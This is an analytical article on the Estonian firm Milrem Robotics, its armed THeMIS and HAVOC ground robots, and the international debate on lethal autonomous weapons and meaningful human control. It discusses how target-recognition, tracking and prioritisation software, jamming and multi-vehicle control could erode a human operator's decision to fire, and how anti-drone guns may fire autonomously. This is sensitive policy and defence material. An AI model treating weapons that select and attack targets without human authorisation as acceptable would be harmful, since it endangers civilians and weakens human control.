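# Milrem Robotics' armed ground robots in the debate on lethal autonomous weapons

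## The company, its armed vehicles and the terms of the dispute

Milrem Robotics is an Estonian company that makes unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which carry no crew and are driven by remote control, their own software, or both. Its best-known product is the THeMIS, a low tracked platform about 2.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, which armies can load with cargo, stretchers, sensors or weapons. The newer HAVOC is an eight-wheeled combat vehicle of about 15 tonnes. Milrem is part of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that pick and attack their own targets) because some of its vehicles carry guns or missiles, and some also have software that steers them or follows a target. The company says a human always controls the weapon. In 2019 the Dutch peace group PAX named it one of four arms makers out of fifty that showed "best practice" on the issue.

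### Who owns Milrem

Kuldar Väärsi, who is still chief executive, founded the company in 2013 as Milrem. It initially maintained heavy military vehicles as well as developing robots. In 2023, EDGE Group, a state-owned arms and technology conglomerate from the United Arab Emirates, bought a controlling stake.

The exact size of EDGE's stake is slightly unclear. EDGE Group's *EDGE Acquires Majority Stake in Milrem Robotics* announced a "majority controlling share". In ERR News' *UAE investor buys majority stake in Estonian robotic vehicle manufacturer*, Väärsi gave the figure as 50 percent, which is not a majority. Either Väärsi was rounding or EDGE's control rests on something besides the share count. The other owners at the time were Väärsi, the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, some Estonian private investors and Milrem's employees. There is no sign of a change since. Grevatt (2025)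 still called EDGE the majority shareholder in *Defense & Security 2025* in November 2025, and Barton (2026) described Milrem as an EDGE company in *Eurosatory 2026* in June 2026.

Milrem kept its headquarters in Tallinn and its managers, but its owner's politics can affect its products. The Emirates present themselves as neutral in Russia's war on Ukraine. When Milrem considered building robots in Ukraine, Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Estonian military robot maker weighs production in Ukraine*, judged that the decision would probably need approval from Abu Dhabi. Any decision about how much a Milrem weapon may do by itself would presumably need the same approval.

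### The armed versions

In most of these versions Milrem builds the vehicle and another firm supplies a remote weapon station, a powered gun or missile mount with cameras, which an operator aims and fires from somewhere else. The same THeMIS can therefore be a cargo carrier or a weapon, depending on what sits on top. The main armed versions, in order:

- November 2016: the ADDER. Milrem and ST Kinetics, part of Singapore Technologies, put a .50-calibre machine gun on a THeMIS and fired it under the eye of the Estonian Defence Forces. The purpose was modest, going by Väärsi's explanation in AI Online's *Milrem*: to check that the platform was stable and that vehicle and weapon station could communicate.
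- 2017: the deFNder Medium, a station from the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal that takes several types of machine gun. It went on Estonia's big Spring Storm exercise that year. In December the partners fired it from a standing vehicle and from a moving one, according to Milrem Robotics' *THeMIS deFNder Medium*.
- February 2019: anti-tank missiles. At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, Milrem and the European missile maker MBDA showed a THeMIS with two MMP missiles and a machine gun for self-defence. Milrem Robotics (2019) billed it as a world first, though it was still a concept.
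- June 2019: the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg fired one by remote control at a test centre in Alabama, as it reported in Kongsberg's *Displays Remote Weapon Station on Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2019). The robot underneath was the Titan, a THeMIS chassis with control technology from the British company QinetiQ.
- June 2022: the Type-X, a larger combat vehicle then in development. Kongsberg tested a station that can take a 30 or 40 mm cannon on it at a Slovenian training ground, before guests from 26 countries, Stronell (2022) reported.
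- 2023: HITROLE, a weapon station from the Italian company Leonardo. At a London arms fair that September Milrem also displayed a THeMIS with a launcher for loitering munitions, small flying bombs that circle until there is something to strike.
- Early 2025: the HAVOC, with room for five tonnes of payload. The options include a 30 mm turret with missile launchers and a minelayer.
- August 2025: the Buria, a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher on a station from the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics. Milrem reported precise fire at up to 1,100 metres in trials in Ukraine, according to Barton (2025), in *Grenade launcher RWS integrated onto THeMIS UGV for Ukraine*.
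- November 2025: a 7.62 mm gun on the LOKI station from Slovenia's Valhalla, which EDGE was promoting to the Thai army. The army was then close to finishing its trials of the THeMIS.
- June 2026: mounts for shooting down drones. One is the Slinger, a 30 mm cannon from the firm EOS with a range beyond 1,000 metres, which Milrem describes in EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics demonstrates robotic C-UAS and combat systems for Eastern Flank Defence* (2026). Another is a quad shotgun for short range, still in testing. Milrem also agreed to work with the missile company Frankenburg on fitting a small interceptor missile to its vehicles, as Joint Forces News' *Milrem Robotics and Frankenburg Technologies Cooperate* (2026) reported.

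Marco van der Hoeven's trade report, *Milrem Robotics launches HAVOC 8×8 Robotic Combat Vehicle*, wrongly presents the HAVOC as the company's first move from unarmed support robots to armed ones, and credits that move to the war in Ukraine. The ADDER had fired its machine gun more than eight years earlier, and more than five years before Russia's full-scale invasion. The war did change the market. Manufacturers had long mounted weapons on robots for exhibitions, but armies showed little enthusiasm and bought few, according to Shephard's *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality* in November 2026. Much of the list above consists of displays, trials and demonstrations, so an entry on it is not evidence that any army fields that version.

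### Unarmed and armed use in Ukraine

Most of the work that THeMIS vehicles are known to have done in Ukraine involves no weapon. Ukrainian forces have used a cargo and casualty-evacuation version and a route-clearance version since 2022. By January 2024 Milrem had delivered 15 vehicles. Its executives said the vehicles were doing well at clearing mines and moving supplies, particularly in the muddy season, when heavy trucks get stuck. Milrem opened an assembly line in the Dutch town of Born in June 2026 with the local company VDL Defentec, and the Netherlands has pledged more than 100 THeMIS to Ukraine (Sprenger, 2026, *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*).

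Milrem announced the first armed THeMIS for Ukraine at a conference in England in January 2025, according to *Milrem Robotics reveals armed UGV to be supplied to Ukraine* (Santos, 2025). This was the grenade-launcher version, and the live-fire trials in Ukraine followed that August.

It remains unconfirmed whether Milrem's armed robots have fought. The closest evidence is a video that Ukraine's 60th Mechanised Brigade published in June 2026, showing a robot with an anti-aircraft gun. The brigade did not name the model, but Auto24's *Роботы выходят на дежурство в ПВО* (2026) identified it as a THeMIS from the Milrem logo on it. The robot was firing at a practice target, and Auto24's writer inferred from the unhurried pace that the scene was at a range or a site some way behind the front. Milrem says that Ukrainian soldiers found its vehicles effective in combat conditions, but that claim covers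 the whole fleet, including unarmed robots that carry shells under fire. The Buria weapon station has been in service with military units since January 2025, but it can also be mounted on a tripod or on other vehicles, so its service does not show that it has been used on a THeMIS. Since the vehicle and the weapon have both been used in the war, it would not be surprising if they had been used together.

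Armed robots from other makers had become a familiar part of the war by late 2026. One, the Droid TW 12.7, held a position for 45 days, according to *Not 300 but almost* (Amir, 2026). That October, the German firm ARX Robotics and Ukraine's Roboneers finished the first big tests of another, as *Germany and Ukraine test armed ground robot for frontline deployment* (Euronews, 2026) reported. *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026) put the number of missions run by ground robots, armed and unarmed, at 100,000 in roughly the first nine months of the year.

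### The terms, on one vehicle

People on different sides of this dispute often use the same words for different machines, so it helps to keep one machine in view. Take a THeMIS with the Buria grenade launcher, standing at the edge of a wood, with its operator a kilometre behind it. (What follows imagines several ways of setting it up. It is not a description of what Milrem sells.)

Under remote control, the operator uses a screen and a radio link to steer the vehicle, turn the launcher, look through its camera and press the trigger. The machine makes no judgements, and if the link fails it stays where it is. Väärsi described the armed THeMIS in roughly these terms in ASDNews' *FN Herstal and Milrem Robotics Exhibit a Weaponized Unmanned* (2017), as one of the "remotely controlled solutions where human operators make all the important decisions".

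Automation means that a machine carries out a function by itself once a person has set it going. A vehicle may have some functions automated and others not. Army Recognition's *Eurosatory 2018* (2018) described a 2018 demonstration in which the THeMIS could drive between waypoints with little help while its machine gun remained under remote operation. A weapon station may likewise keep its sights on a moving target that the operator has picked. Calling such a vehicle "autonomous" fairly describes its driving but does not indicate who decides to shoot.

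Now suppose the software also searches the camera picture, marks a figure in the tree line as an enemy soldier and swings the launcher round. With a human in the loop, the launcher cannot fire until the operator authorises that particular engagement. With a human on the loop, it can fire by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. The operator may see the same screen and buttons in both setups, but they differ when the operator does nothing, whether because of distraction, doubt or a radio jammed by the enemy. The launcher will not fire with a human in the loop but may well fire with a human on the loop, and if the radio is jammed, the operator can no longer supervise it.

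A lethal autonomous weapon, as most people use the term, is a weapon system that selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. This excludes the remotely controlled THeMIS, and also one that must wait for the operator's permission to fire, provided the operator really chooses the target. A THeMIS that fired with nobody watching would meet the definition. Definitions differ on a version that fires under supervision. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons counts such systems as autonomous even if an operator can override them. China, in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, listed the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started as one of the defining features, so a THeMIS with a working stop button would not qualify. A government that uses a definition like China's can therefore support a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons" that would cover very little that anyone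 is likely to build.

Barton found that the developers of the anti-drone quad shotgun want it to detect, track and engage drones with as much autonomy as possible. If they succeed, the gun would choose its own targets, but those targets would be machines. Whether it would count as a lethal autonomous weapon depends partly on how "lethal" is defined and partly on whether people might be in the line of fire.

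Campaigners answer much of this by focusing on the person instead of the machine. Their standard is meaningful human control, which means that a person understands the weapon and its setting well enough to decide on, and answer for, each use of force. This is stricter than having a human in the loop. For example, a THeMIS operator might approve one marked figure after another on a blurred thermal image, spending a few seconds on each, with no idea why the software marked them. The grenade launcher would fire only with the operator's permission, but the operator would hardly be deciding anything. One weakness of the standard is that nobody has fixed how much understanding or time is enough. A rival phrase in the UN talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", explicitly allows the required control to vary with the weapon and the situation. A THeMIS shooting at drones over an empty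 field might then need less control than one firing grenades into a village.

### Where states argue about it

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its member states, including Estonia, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to all member states and consists largely of diplomats with military and legal advisers. It works out what the law of armed conflict already requires of such weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm proportionate, and whether states need new rules. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text that all the others accept. This gives the countries most interested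 in building autonomous weapons a veto over the rules for them, and it pushes drafters towards wording that each side can interpret its own way. Defenders of the arrangement reply that rules without the big military powers would not bind the armies that matter. The history of landmines and cluster munitions gives some support to both views. Groups of states frustrated with the CCW agreed outright bans outside it in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The UN General Assembly is an alternative forum because it can pass resolutions by majority vote, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding.

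## Which functions of an armed Milrem vehicle are automated

Milrem sells software that can do much of the driving, and some of its partners' weapon mounts have software that finds and tracks targets. A person gives the command to fire in every version whose firing arrangements Milrem has described, although the anti-drone shotgun now in testing may become an exception. Milrem does not seem to have published a full account of one armed vehicle in one engagement, so an account of a THeMIS driving out to watch a road and firing on enemy soldiers there has to combine what is known about several versions.

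### Driving into position

With Milrem's intelligent functions kit (MIFIK), the operator marks a series of points on a map and the vehicle drives from one to the next with nobody steering. Milrem Robotics demonstrated this function, called waypoint navigation, on an Estonian firing range in December 2017. According to Milrem Robotics' *Robotics Solutions for Challenging Environments*, an undated brochure from before the HAVOC, the kit now also lets the operator change the route while the vehicle is moving, mark areas it must avoid, and make its behaviour depend on a place or an event. The vehicle can also patrol in a loop, retrace its path and work its way free when stuck.

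The clearest public explanation of how a THeMIS follows a route is in *Making the Milrem Themis UGV ready for autonomous operations* (Mathiassen, Baksaas et al., 2021), which describes software that the Norwegian defence research institute FFI wrote for its own test vehicle. The software draws a smooth path through the waypoints and keeps comparing the vehicle's position and heading with it. The further the vehicle strays, the more sharply the software turns it back, by running one track faster than the other. On a snowy field, the vehicle returned to the path even after starting as much as two metres to the side.

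To avoid obstacles, the vehicle also uses cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics demonstrates off-road autonomy* describes a 2021 demonstration in which an operator stepped into the path of a moving THeMIS. The vehicle stopped, then continued once the way was clear. The demonstration also included follow-me, in which a vehicle follows a walking soldier or another vehicle instead of a planned route.

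Demonstrations tend to make a product look good, and woods are harder to drive through than firing ranges. Shephard's *Estonian UGV trial demonstrates work done and work to be done* reports an official's claim that forest trials in Estonia in June 2023 had shown a high level of autonomy, but the organisers had not yet published their report. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026) found that a THeMIS running FFI's own software coped with open ground and wide trails but struggled in dense vegetation and narrow passages, where some of its choices were close to random. The paper judged the software unready for operational use. FFI did not test Milrem's system, which may be better, but an operator sending an armed vehicle through a wood should probably still expect to do some of the steering.

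Automated movement can overlap with targeting. In 2019 Milrem told PAX that its autonomy work covered only movement, according to Slijper (2019), in *Slippery Slope*. Its 2022 control software could calculate routes for missions to search, intercept or shadow, as Savage (2022) reported in *Eurosatory 2022*. A route for intercepting something depends on where it is going. Although the software chooses only the route, that route determines where an armed vehicle's gun will be.

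### Finding and following a target

Once the vehicle overlooks the road, the simplest way to search the road is for the operator to turn the weapon mount and watch its camera. On the FN Herstal version at Estonia's Spring Storm exercise in 2019, the operator could walk with the troops, using a portable controller and a screen or goggles, according to Mönch's *Weaponised UGV for Urban and Rural Applications*. Janes (2019) reported that the mount's optics gave a 360-degree view and had some target detection.

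Software can take over more of the surveillance. Along with the 2017 driving demonstration, Milrem described a possible patrol vehicle that would detect approaching people or vehicles and alert an operator, who would control the trigger. The company's later brochure lists target detection among the functions of its control software, and a diagram in it shows places for other companies' image-classification and facial-recognition programs. The diagram does not show that anyone has fitted these programs to an armed THeMIS, and the brochure has no example of facial recognition directing a weapon. But the control software handles data from both weapons and cameras, so such a connection looks technically possible.

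The most detailed claims concern HITROLE, the Leonardo mount. Milrem Robotics (2023) advertised it with AI functions for target acquisition, recognition, prioritisation and tracking. These are standard military terms, and each covers a different job:

- Acquisition means picking a possible target out of the scene and bringing the sight onto it. On our road, the software might notice a warm shape by a ditch. The operator can do the same by eye, only more slowly.
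- Recognition means sorting the shape into a class, such as person, lorry or tank. Recognising a person does not settle whether that person is a soldier, let alone one who is wounded or trying to surrender.
- Prioritisation puts several possible targets in order, perhaps by how near or how dangerous they seem. The operator can presumably ignore the order. Milrem's announcement did not explain how the software arrives at it.
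- Tracking keeps the sight on a target as the target or the vehicle moves. The operator no longer has to follow it with a joystick, which makes a hit more likely.

None of these functions amounts to deciding to fire. A soldier at the top of the list may be standing beside a family, or may have dropped his rifle since the software marked him. The operator has to judge whether the target is lawful, whether the likely harm to others is acceptable, and whether to shoot now or wait. But the functions affect what the operator sees and in what order. If the software never marks the family, the operator has to notice them unaided.

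### Authorising, firing and assessing

Milrem said that a human operator always carries out the engagement with the HITROLE version. FN Herstal's Igor Klapka said in 2019 that the human stays in the loop. So the operator looks at the picture, decides whether to fire, and sends the command. The software may keep the sight on the target, but by these accounts it cannot authorize firing.

Leonardo, which makes the mount, has a looser policy. It told Slijper that its position fitted recognised standards for humans on the loop as well as in the loop, which would allow a weapon to fire under human supervision. The requirement for a human decision on the THeMIS HITROLE therefore rests more on Milrem's statement about that product than on any general Leonardo rule.

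In the version with ST Engineering's ADDER mount, the fire command travelled over a separate radio link from the one used for general control, according to Mönch. This presumably lowers the risk that a fault in the general control link will set off the weapon. After the mount aims and the gun fires, the operator checks the result through the camera. Milrem's public material does not describe software that judges whether the shot hit or whether it hurt anyone else. The control software in the brochure does record and replay data, which could help investigators if the recording is good enough. Chomsky (2026) reported in *Milrem Robotics showcases robotic counter-UAS and combat systems for Eastern Flank defence* that a drone on a cable can add a view from above on the HAVOC.

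### How far away the operator can be

Published control distances for the THeMIS run from 100 metres to 10 kilometres by radio, and much further by satellite. Some of the disagreement disappears once each figure has a date and a configuration:

- April 2019, ST Engineering version: 1,000 metres in urban terrain and 2,500 metres in rural areas. Mönch ran this demonstration together with FN Herstal's exercise, so the figures can look like FN Herstal's. But the vehicle built for control beyond the operator's sight was the ST Engineering one, as both Ball (2019), in *BVLOS Combat UGV Demonstrated During Live Fire Exercise*, and Army Technology reported. For the FN Herstal version, Milrem's export director said the exercise would help establish the actual range.
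- November 2019, no particular version: 100 metres, within sight, with two soldiers operating the vehicle. This is Slijper's figure, and it does not fit the demonstration seven months earlier. It may describe an older or more basic controller.
- Undated, the THeMIS in Milrem's brochure: up to 10 kilometres. Barton gave the same figure in June 2026.
- June 2024, with Starlink: Milrem and a partner fitted satellite communications to the THeMIS for longer-range control, Defense Mirror's *Milrem Robotics* reported.
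- 2025, vehicles in Ukraine: more than 1.5 kilometres by radio. Milrem gave this figure in a sponsored article, Milrem Robotics' *How MILREM is Redefining Tactical Autonomy with Next-Gen UGVs*, and added that control over hundreds of kilometres by satellite had worked for another customer.

Hills, buildings and trees shorten radio range, so a catalogue maximum is a poor guide to the range a platoon gets in a village. The satellite figure is for controlling the vehicle, and Milrem did not say that the customer had fired a weapon by satellite.

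Aviation & Defence Universe reported that the grenade launcher engaged targets at 1,100 metres in the Buria trials in Ukraine. That is the distance from the vehicle to the target, and it can add to the distance between the operator and the vehicle. An operator 1.5 kilometres behind a THeMIS that is firing 1.1 kilometres ahead could be 2.6 kilometres from the people under fire, and might know only what the camera shows about them.

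### When the link fails

Milrem does not appear to have published what an armed THeMIS does when it loses its operator's signal. The brochure lists a "return home" function but does not specify whether losing the link triggers it. In the 2021 demonstration, the operator ordered the return. The vehicle might instead stop or continue to its next waypoint. Since buyers can tie its behaviour to events, its response may vary between armies.

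Mathiassen and colleagues provide limited evidence of what the THeMIS does when it loses the operator's signal. They write that their software "keeps the vehicle alive", which seems to refer to a regular signal that the THeMIS needs in order to keep running. This signal passes between a computer on the vehicle and the vehicle's own controller, so it could continue after the operator's radio had stopped working. Their paper also includes an emergency-stop state but does not link it to a lost operator signal.

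With a human in the loop, a weapon should fire no new shots after it loses its link to the operator. For Milrem's weapons, this is an inference from a press release, and a technical description would be better evidence. It would also help to know whether the gun finishes a burst already under way when the link is lost, and whether the mount keeps tracking.

Jamming makes these questions practical. In its sponsored article, Milrem wrote that Russian jamming had not caused the loss of any THeMIS in Ukraine, and credited encryption and robust communication protocols. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the vehicles the article described were unarmed. Encryption stops an enemy from reading or faking commands, but it does not prevent jamming. Jamming could also cut contact with a vehicle for ten minutes without causing its loss.

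In the same article Milrem argued that autonomous navigation makes the HAVOC more resistant to jamming. This is reasonable, because a vehicle that can steer itself does not need constant instructions. The worry is that the same reasoning applies to the gun, since an army under heavy jamming has a motive to let it fire without a command. Milrem has not announced such a mode for the guns it offers against ground targets. In *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, FFI, whose tests with the agency included a THeMIS, lists movement under jamming and communication between operator, vehicle and weapon station among the problems still to be solved before armed vehicles can fight this way.

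### When pressing the trigger is not much of a decision

Even with a working link, an operator may not have much control. If the picture arrives half a second late, a person running at five metres a second is two and a half metres from where the operator sees them. Smoke or a dirty lens can hide a white flag. These are general concerns about remote weapons, and Milrem has not published figures for delay or picture quality that would show how serious they are on its vehicles.

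Milrem advertises the software's ranking, but how operators respond to it is not publicly known. A general worry is that an operator who has repeatedly found the first suggestion sensible may check the next one less carefully, particularly under fire. A tired soldier without the software can also shoot the wrong person, so the fair comparison is with that soldier rather than with perfect judgement.

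Milrem openly intends one person to handle several vehicles. Its 2022 control software let an operator monitor and remotely control up to six unmanned platforms, including ground vehicles and small drones, and the company's head of systems engineering told Savage that the number could rise. The software's successor, ARCOS, launched in September 2025, lets a single operator manage multiple vehicles and their payloads, according to EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics Launches ARCOS-Next Gen Command Suite for Collaborative Robotic Operations* (2025). Six years earlier, Slijper had counted two soldiers for one vehicle.

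Having one operator control six vehicles clearly saves labour on supply runs. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* notes that most unmanned systems in use need crews of several people. When the vehicles are armed, the operator can attend to one while the other five are idle, but if three find targets at once, the operator must divide attention among three decisions or delay some of them. ARCOS also filters out battlefield data that it treats as unnecessary. Some filtering is unavoidable because nobody can watch six full video feeds properly, but it could remove a detail showing that a figure is a farmer before the operator sees it. ARCOS does let one person control several vehicles, but Milrem has not described anyone using it to fire from several at once, so the danger is a general one.

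Human authorisation looks hardest to keep when the target is a drone. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last 1,000 metres, all within the Slinger cannon's range. A person can probably approve a shot in that time if the sensors spot the drone at once and it comes alone. If the quad shotgun had to fire at 50 metres, the same drone would be less than two seconds away, too close for the gun to wait for permission and still fire in time. This helps explain why the shotgun's developers want as much autonomy as possible. They gave Barton no details of the sensors or of how the gun turns towards a target.

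Automatic fire at incoming machines is not new. Slijper describes SeaRAM, a ship-defence missile system that can detect, track and engage threats by itself, and accepts that some of the weapons in the PAX study had been in service for years without major legal or ethical problems. But a THeMIS is more likely than a warship to have infantry or villagers around it, and its gun may be able to point at them. Milrem offers the HAVOC, with its 30 mm cannon, for use against both aerial and ground threats. If an army allowed such a cannon to fire at drones without human approval, a software setting might be what kept it from firing at people on the ground in the same way.

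## Milrem's promise of human control and how campaigners have judged it

A software setting may be all that stops a gun from firing by itself, so the manufacturer's promises matter. Milrem stated its position in two emails to PAX in September 2019, when the peace group was surveying arms makers for *Slippery Slope*. Slijper quoted the company's view that "human control should always be maintained over all defense systems, including weapon systems". A spokesperson added that Milrem developed autonomy only for the mobility of its vehicles, so they could drive between waypoints and avoid obstacles, and that it was "simply not possible to autonomously target". The spokesperson also said that Milrem always chose partners who shared its values, and that this ensured the finished product would live up to them.

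Milrem can hold to the principle of human control whatever its engineers invent. But the remark about mobility described the engineering of 2019, and new software could make it untrue without anyone at Milrem changing their mind. The assurance about partners depends on the conduct of other companies, which Milrem can only partly see.

### What Milrem has said since

Väärsi repeated the promise in 2022. Asked in the MilTech interview *The Continuing Evolutions of UGVs* (Barone, 2022) whether attitudes to such vehicles were changing, he said that people no longer saw armed ones as killer robots. He said that Milrem was not proposing to hand weapons to AI, which only supported the vehicle's movement, and that "weapons will always remain fully under human control". He also said that Milrem's biggest team was the software developers working on AI and autonomy, and that he expected autonomy to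 grow significantly. This does not contradict the promise, since driving through a forest is a hard software problem. But it does suggest that the promise depends more on Milrem's restraint than on a lack of technical staff.

That interview seems to contain the most recent explicit promise by a named Milrem executive about all of the company's weapons. Later statements are narrower or vaguer. In 2023 Milrem Robotics wrote that a human operator always engages the target, but only about the HITROLE version. The announcement of the 2025 grenade-launcher trials, Aviation & Defence Universe's *Milrem Robotics and Frontline integrate THeMIS UGV and BURIA RWS*, describes the weapon as a "remotely operated fire support system", which is how it works now but doesn't commit anyone to keeping it that way. In September 2025 Milrem's chief sales officer, Patrick Shepherd, told Saxena (2025), in *UGVs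 Are Here to Enhance Soldiers, Not Replace Them*, that the vehicles were tools to enhance the human element on the battlefield, a description that could also fit a robot that chose its own targets.

Mönch quoted the assurance that the human stays in the loop from Igor Klapka of FN Herstal, not from anyone at Milrem. Klapka was well placed to know how his company's mount fired but could not make promises for Milrem.

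By 2026 the tone of Milrem's marketing had changed. Before the Eurosatory arms fair that June, the company proposed a zone of robots along NATO's border from Finland to Poland. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Milrem Robotics presents a solution for robotised Eastern Flank defence* describes a plan in which unmanned systems would make first contact, deliver direct fire and absorb losses, and "autonomous battle groups" would take on high-risk engagements. One of the plan's three principles is that deterrence requires "credible robotic lethality". The announcement does not repeat the promise of human control, but that does not mean Milrem has withdrawn it, and "autonomous" may refer only to driving. Väärsi also said that the robots would buy time for decision-making, which suggests that people would still make some of the decisions. Even so, a company that proposes autonomous battle groups should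 explain who authorises their fire.

Slijper had noticed the opposite trend in 2019. Arms makers had long used "autonomous" as a selling point, but once the public debate started, many had begun to write "human in the loop" into product descriptions. With a large war in Europe, calling a weapon "autonomous" may again help sell it.

### How PAX arrived at "best practice"

PAX co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wants states to ban lethal autonomous weapons, so its praise for an arms company is some evidence in the company's favor, though how much depends on what PAX measured.

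PAX chose fifty companies, starting with the world's largest arms producers, then adding smaller ones active in unmanned systems and about a dozen niche firms. It asked each whether it was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or their key components, and whether it had a policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to them. PAX defined these weapons as ones that can "autonomously select and attack targets without meaningful human control". Eleven companies replied, only one of them American, and eight of the eleven answered the questions.

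PAX then combined the answers with public information and rated four companies as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. Milrem shared the top group with Italy's Leonardo, Britain's QinetiQ and the French vehicle maker Arquus, then owned by Volvo. To be rated best practice, a company had to respond with a clearly framed position or policy for keeping the human in the loop. It did not have to let anyone inspect its vehicles or code, so the rating mostly reflected its answer. Slijper wrote that PAX drew no conclusions from how autonomous the products seemed to be, because much of the technical information was not public.

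PAX's rating was a little loose even as a grade for companies' answers. In the key to its table, companies that explained how they ensure human control count as best practice, but some of them count as medium concern if they were working on relevant autonomous technology. It is hard to tell from that wording why Milrem, the maker of the THeMIS, belonged in one group and not the other. PAX presumably went by how clear the reply was. It objected, for instance, that BAE Systems had promised human "input" over the use of force, which suggests a weaker role than "control". Yet Leonardo got the top rating with a position that accepted humans on the loop as well as in it.

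Many companies in the high-concern group worked on relevant technology and sent no meaningful reply, so Milrem's better rating partly reflected its willingness to answer. PAX had a reasonable motive for rewarding replies, since it hoped that more public statements would strengthen the norm of human control. Employees, journalists and customers can also quote a published answer back at the company. But the rating does not show that PAX checked Milrem's robots and found them safe. It also did not take controversial exports into account.

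Slijper of PAX wrote that the THeMIS had received most of the attention given to ground robots and appeared to have become the industry standard for tracked vehicles of its kind. Established arms producers saw it as a platform for developing armed robots. Slijper judged it "far from being a lethal autonomous weapon" at the time, citing its two operators and short control range, but both points are now out of date.

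### Is the autonomy still only for movement?

The software that Milrem advertises most is largely for driving. A company representative told Janes that AI enables autonomous driving in the HAVOC, which was on display with a machine gun and missiles.

That description no longer fits everything Milrem offers, because HITROLE has target-recognition software and Milrem advertises target detection for its own control software. In September 2023, Milrem displayed a THeMIS that launches Hunter 2-S drones, which are loitering munitions from Halcon, an EDGE subsidiary. According to Army Technology's *THeMIS Hybrid Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, the drones can fly a planned route, cooperate as a swarm, and linger over an area identifying targets until a human operator directs them to attack. In 2019, PAX worried most about loitering munitions like these because it thought they were one step from working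 without meaningful human control.

Whether the 2019 answer is now false depends on what "to target" means. If it means to find, identify and follow something, some of Milrem's vehicles can do it with little help. If it means to decide on an attack, the answer still seems to hold, since a person gives the order in both of the 2023 versions.

Milrem's best reply is that it builds the vehicle and the driving software, its partners build the weapons, and a human fires them. This meets its central promise of human control. But Milrem told PAX that its choice of partners guaranteed the final product, so it cannot easily disclaim responsibility for a partner's target-recognition software. A more accurate promise today would be that software may help find targets but may not decide to attack them.

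### Partners

Milrem's assurance that its partners shared its values was already doubtful when the company gave it. Slijper's study named Lockheed Martin and Raytheon among the companies that had integrated and tested weapons on the THeMIS, and rated both as high concern. ST Engineering, which supplied the ADDER, told PAX that it was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and obeyed Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and its treaty obligations. PAX concluded that the company apparently had no specific position on increasingly autonomous weapons.

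In Milrem's defence, a company that ignores a survey does not necessarily disagree with it. The Lockheed Martin and Raytheon missile firings also used the Titan. QinetiQ, which co-developed the Titan, had given PAX a firmer answer than Milrem's. QinetiQ's policy prohibited developing any system that could fire a weapon without human intervention. On an armed Titan, it said, only trained military personnel could make decisions about both acquiring targets and firing. That seems to rule out some of what Milrem now advertises with HITROLE.

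### EDGE

EDGE bought control of Milrem more than three years after the emails to PAX. A subsidiary's promise does not bind its parent, and EDGE does not seem to have publicly adopted Milrem's. EDGE Group's own *EDGE Code of Conduct* (2024) requires suppliers, distributors, customers and other partners to commit to responsible business practices, but this duty is so general that a company could accept it while holding almost any view on autonomous weapons.

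EDGE's ownership matters because EDGE also gives Milrem work. Shepherd told Saxena that Milrem was designing the HAVOC as a technology demonstrator under a contract with EDGE. Shephard's *Milrem expands partnerships as it outlines NATO eastern flank defence plans* (2026) reported that the Emirates are the launch customer for the Vector, a large tracked vehicle, and that Väärsi expects to send the first batch in 2029–30. EOS is working with Milrem to put its R400 weapon mount on the THeMIS for another Emirati programme. If the Emirati army asked for a firing mode with less human control, Milrem's managers would have to refuse a major customer that is also the state that owns their controlling shareholder.

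There is no sign that this has happened. Shepherd said EDGE was supportive on the board, and that the board had told managers to put helping Ukraine and learning from the war ahead of profit. He had an obvious reason to speak well of his company's owner, but his account is at least specific. EDGE's Hunter 2-S also counts slightly in its favour because, according to the weapon's public description, a person decides whether to attack.

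### Licensed producers and buyers

The Dutch production line raises fairly few questions, since VDL Defentec is building Milrem's own vehicle for a known recipient, Ukraine. The Australian plan is less definite. On 7 October 2026 Milrem signed a memorandum with Hanwha Defence Australia, part of a South Korean arms group, which had already bought one THeMIS. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026), Hanwha would market the vehicle, pursue local production, and fit payloads to meet regional customers' requirements. Milrem would contribute engineering expertise and transfer technology.

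The article mentions no terms on human control. News of a memorandum seldom includes such detail, and the parties can still write terms into later contracts. But Hanwha is a test of the claim about shared values. It was one of PAX's fifty companies in 2019, when PAX listed its SGR-1A sentry robot as an example of an autonomous system and recorded no policy or statement from the company. Hanwha may well have adopted a policy since then.

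The memorandum also includes an option to put MIFIK, Milrem's navigation kit, on Hanwha's Redback and Huntsman armoured vehicles. In that case Milrem could truthfully say it had supplied autonomy only for movement. But Hanwha and its customer would decide how the gun was fired, so the statement would reveal very little about human control of it.

The same gap exists with every buyer, because an army that owns a THeMIS can mount a different weapon or commission different software. The vehicle was in use or in trials in 20 countries by October 2026. Milrem can reply that armies, not manufacturers, decide how to use weapons and answer for it under the law of armed conflict. This is true but incomplete. Milrem could also refuse to help with an integration it disliked, and Estonia licenses exports of military goods. These are real checks, but they presumably get weaker as more of the production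 and know-how moves abroad, whereas a contract clause would still apply to the technology there.

### A policy, a committee and contract clauses

PAX recommended a clause barring the buyer or partner from using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. It also wanted companies to commit publicly, adopt a clear policy, have an ethics committee assess each new project, make meaningful human control part of the design process, and let employees discuss their concerns openly.

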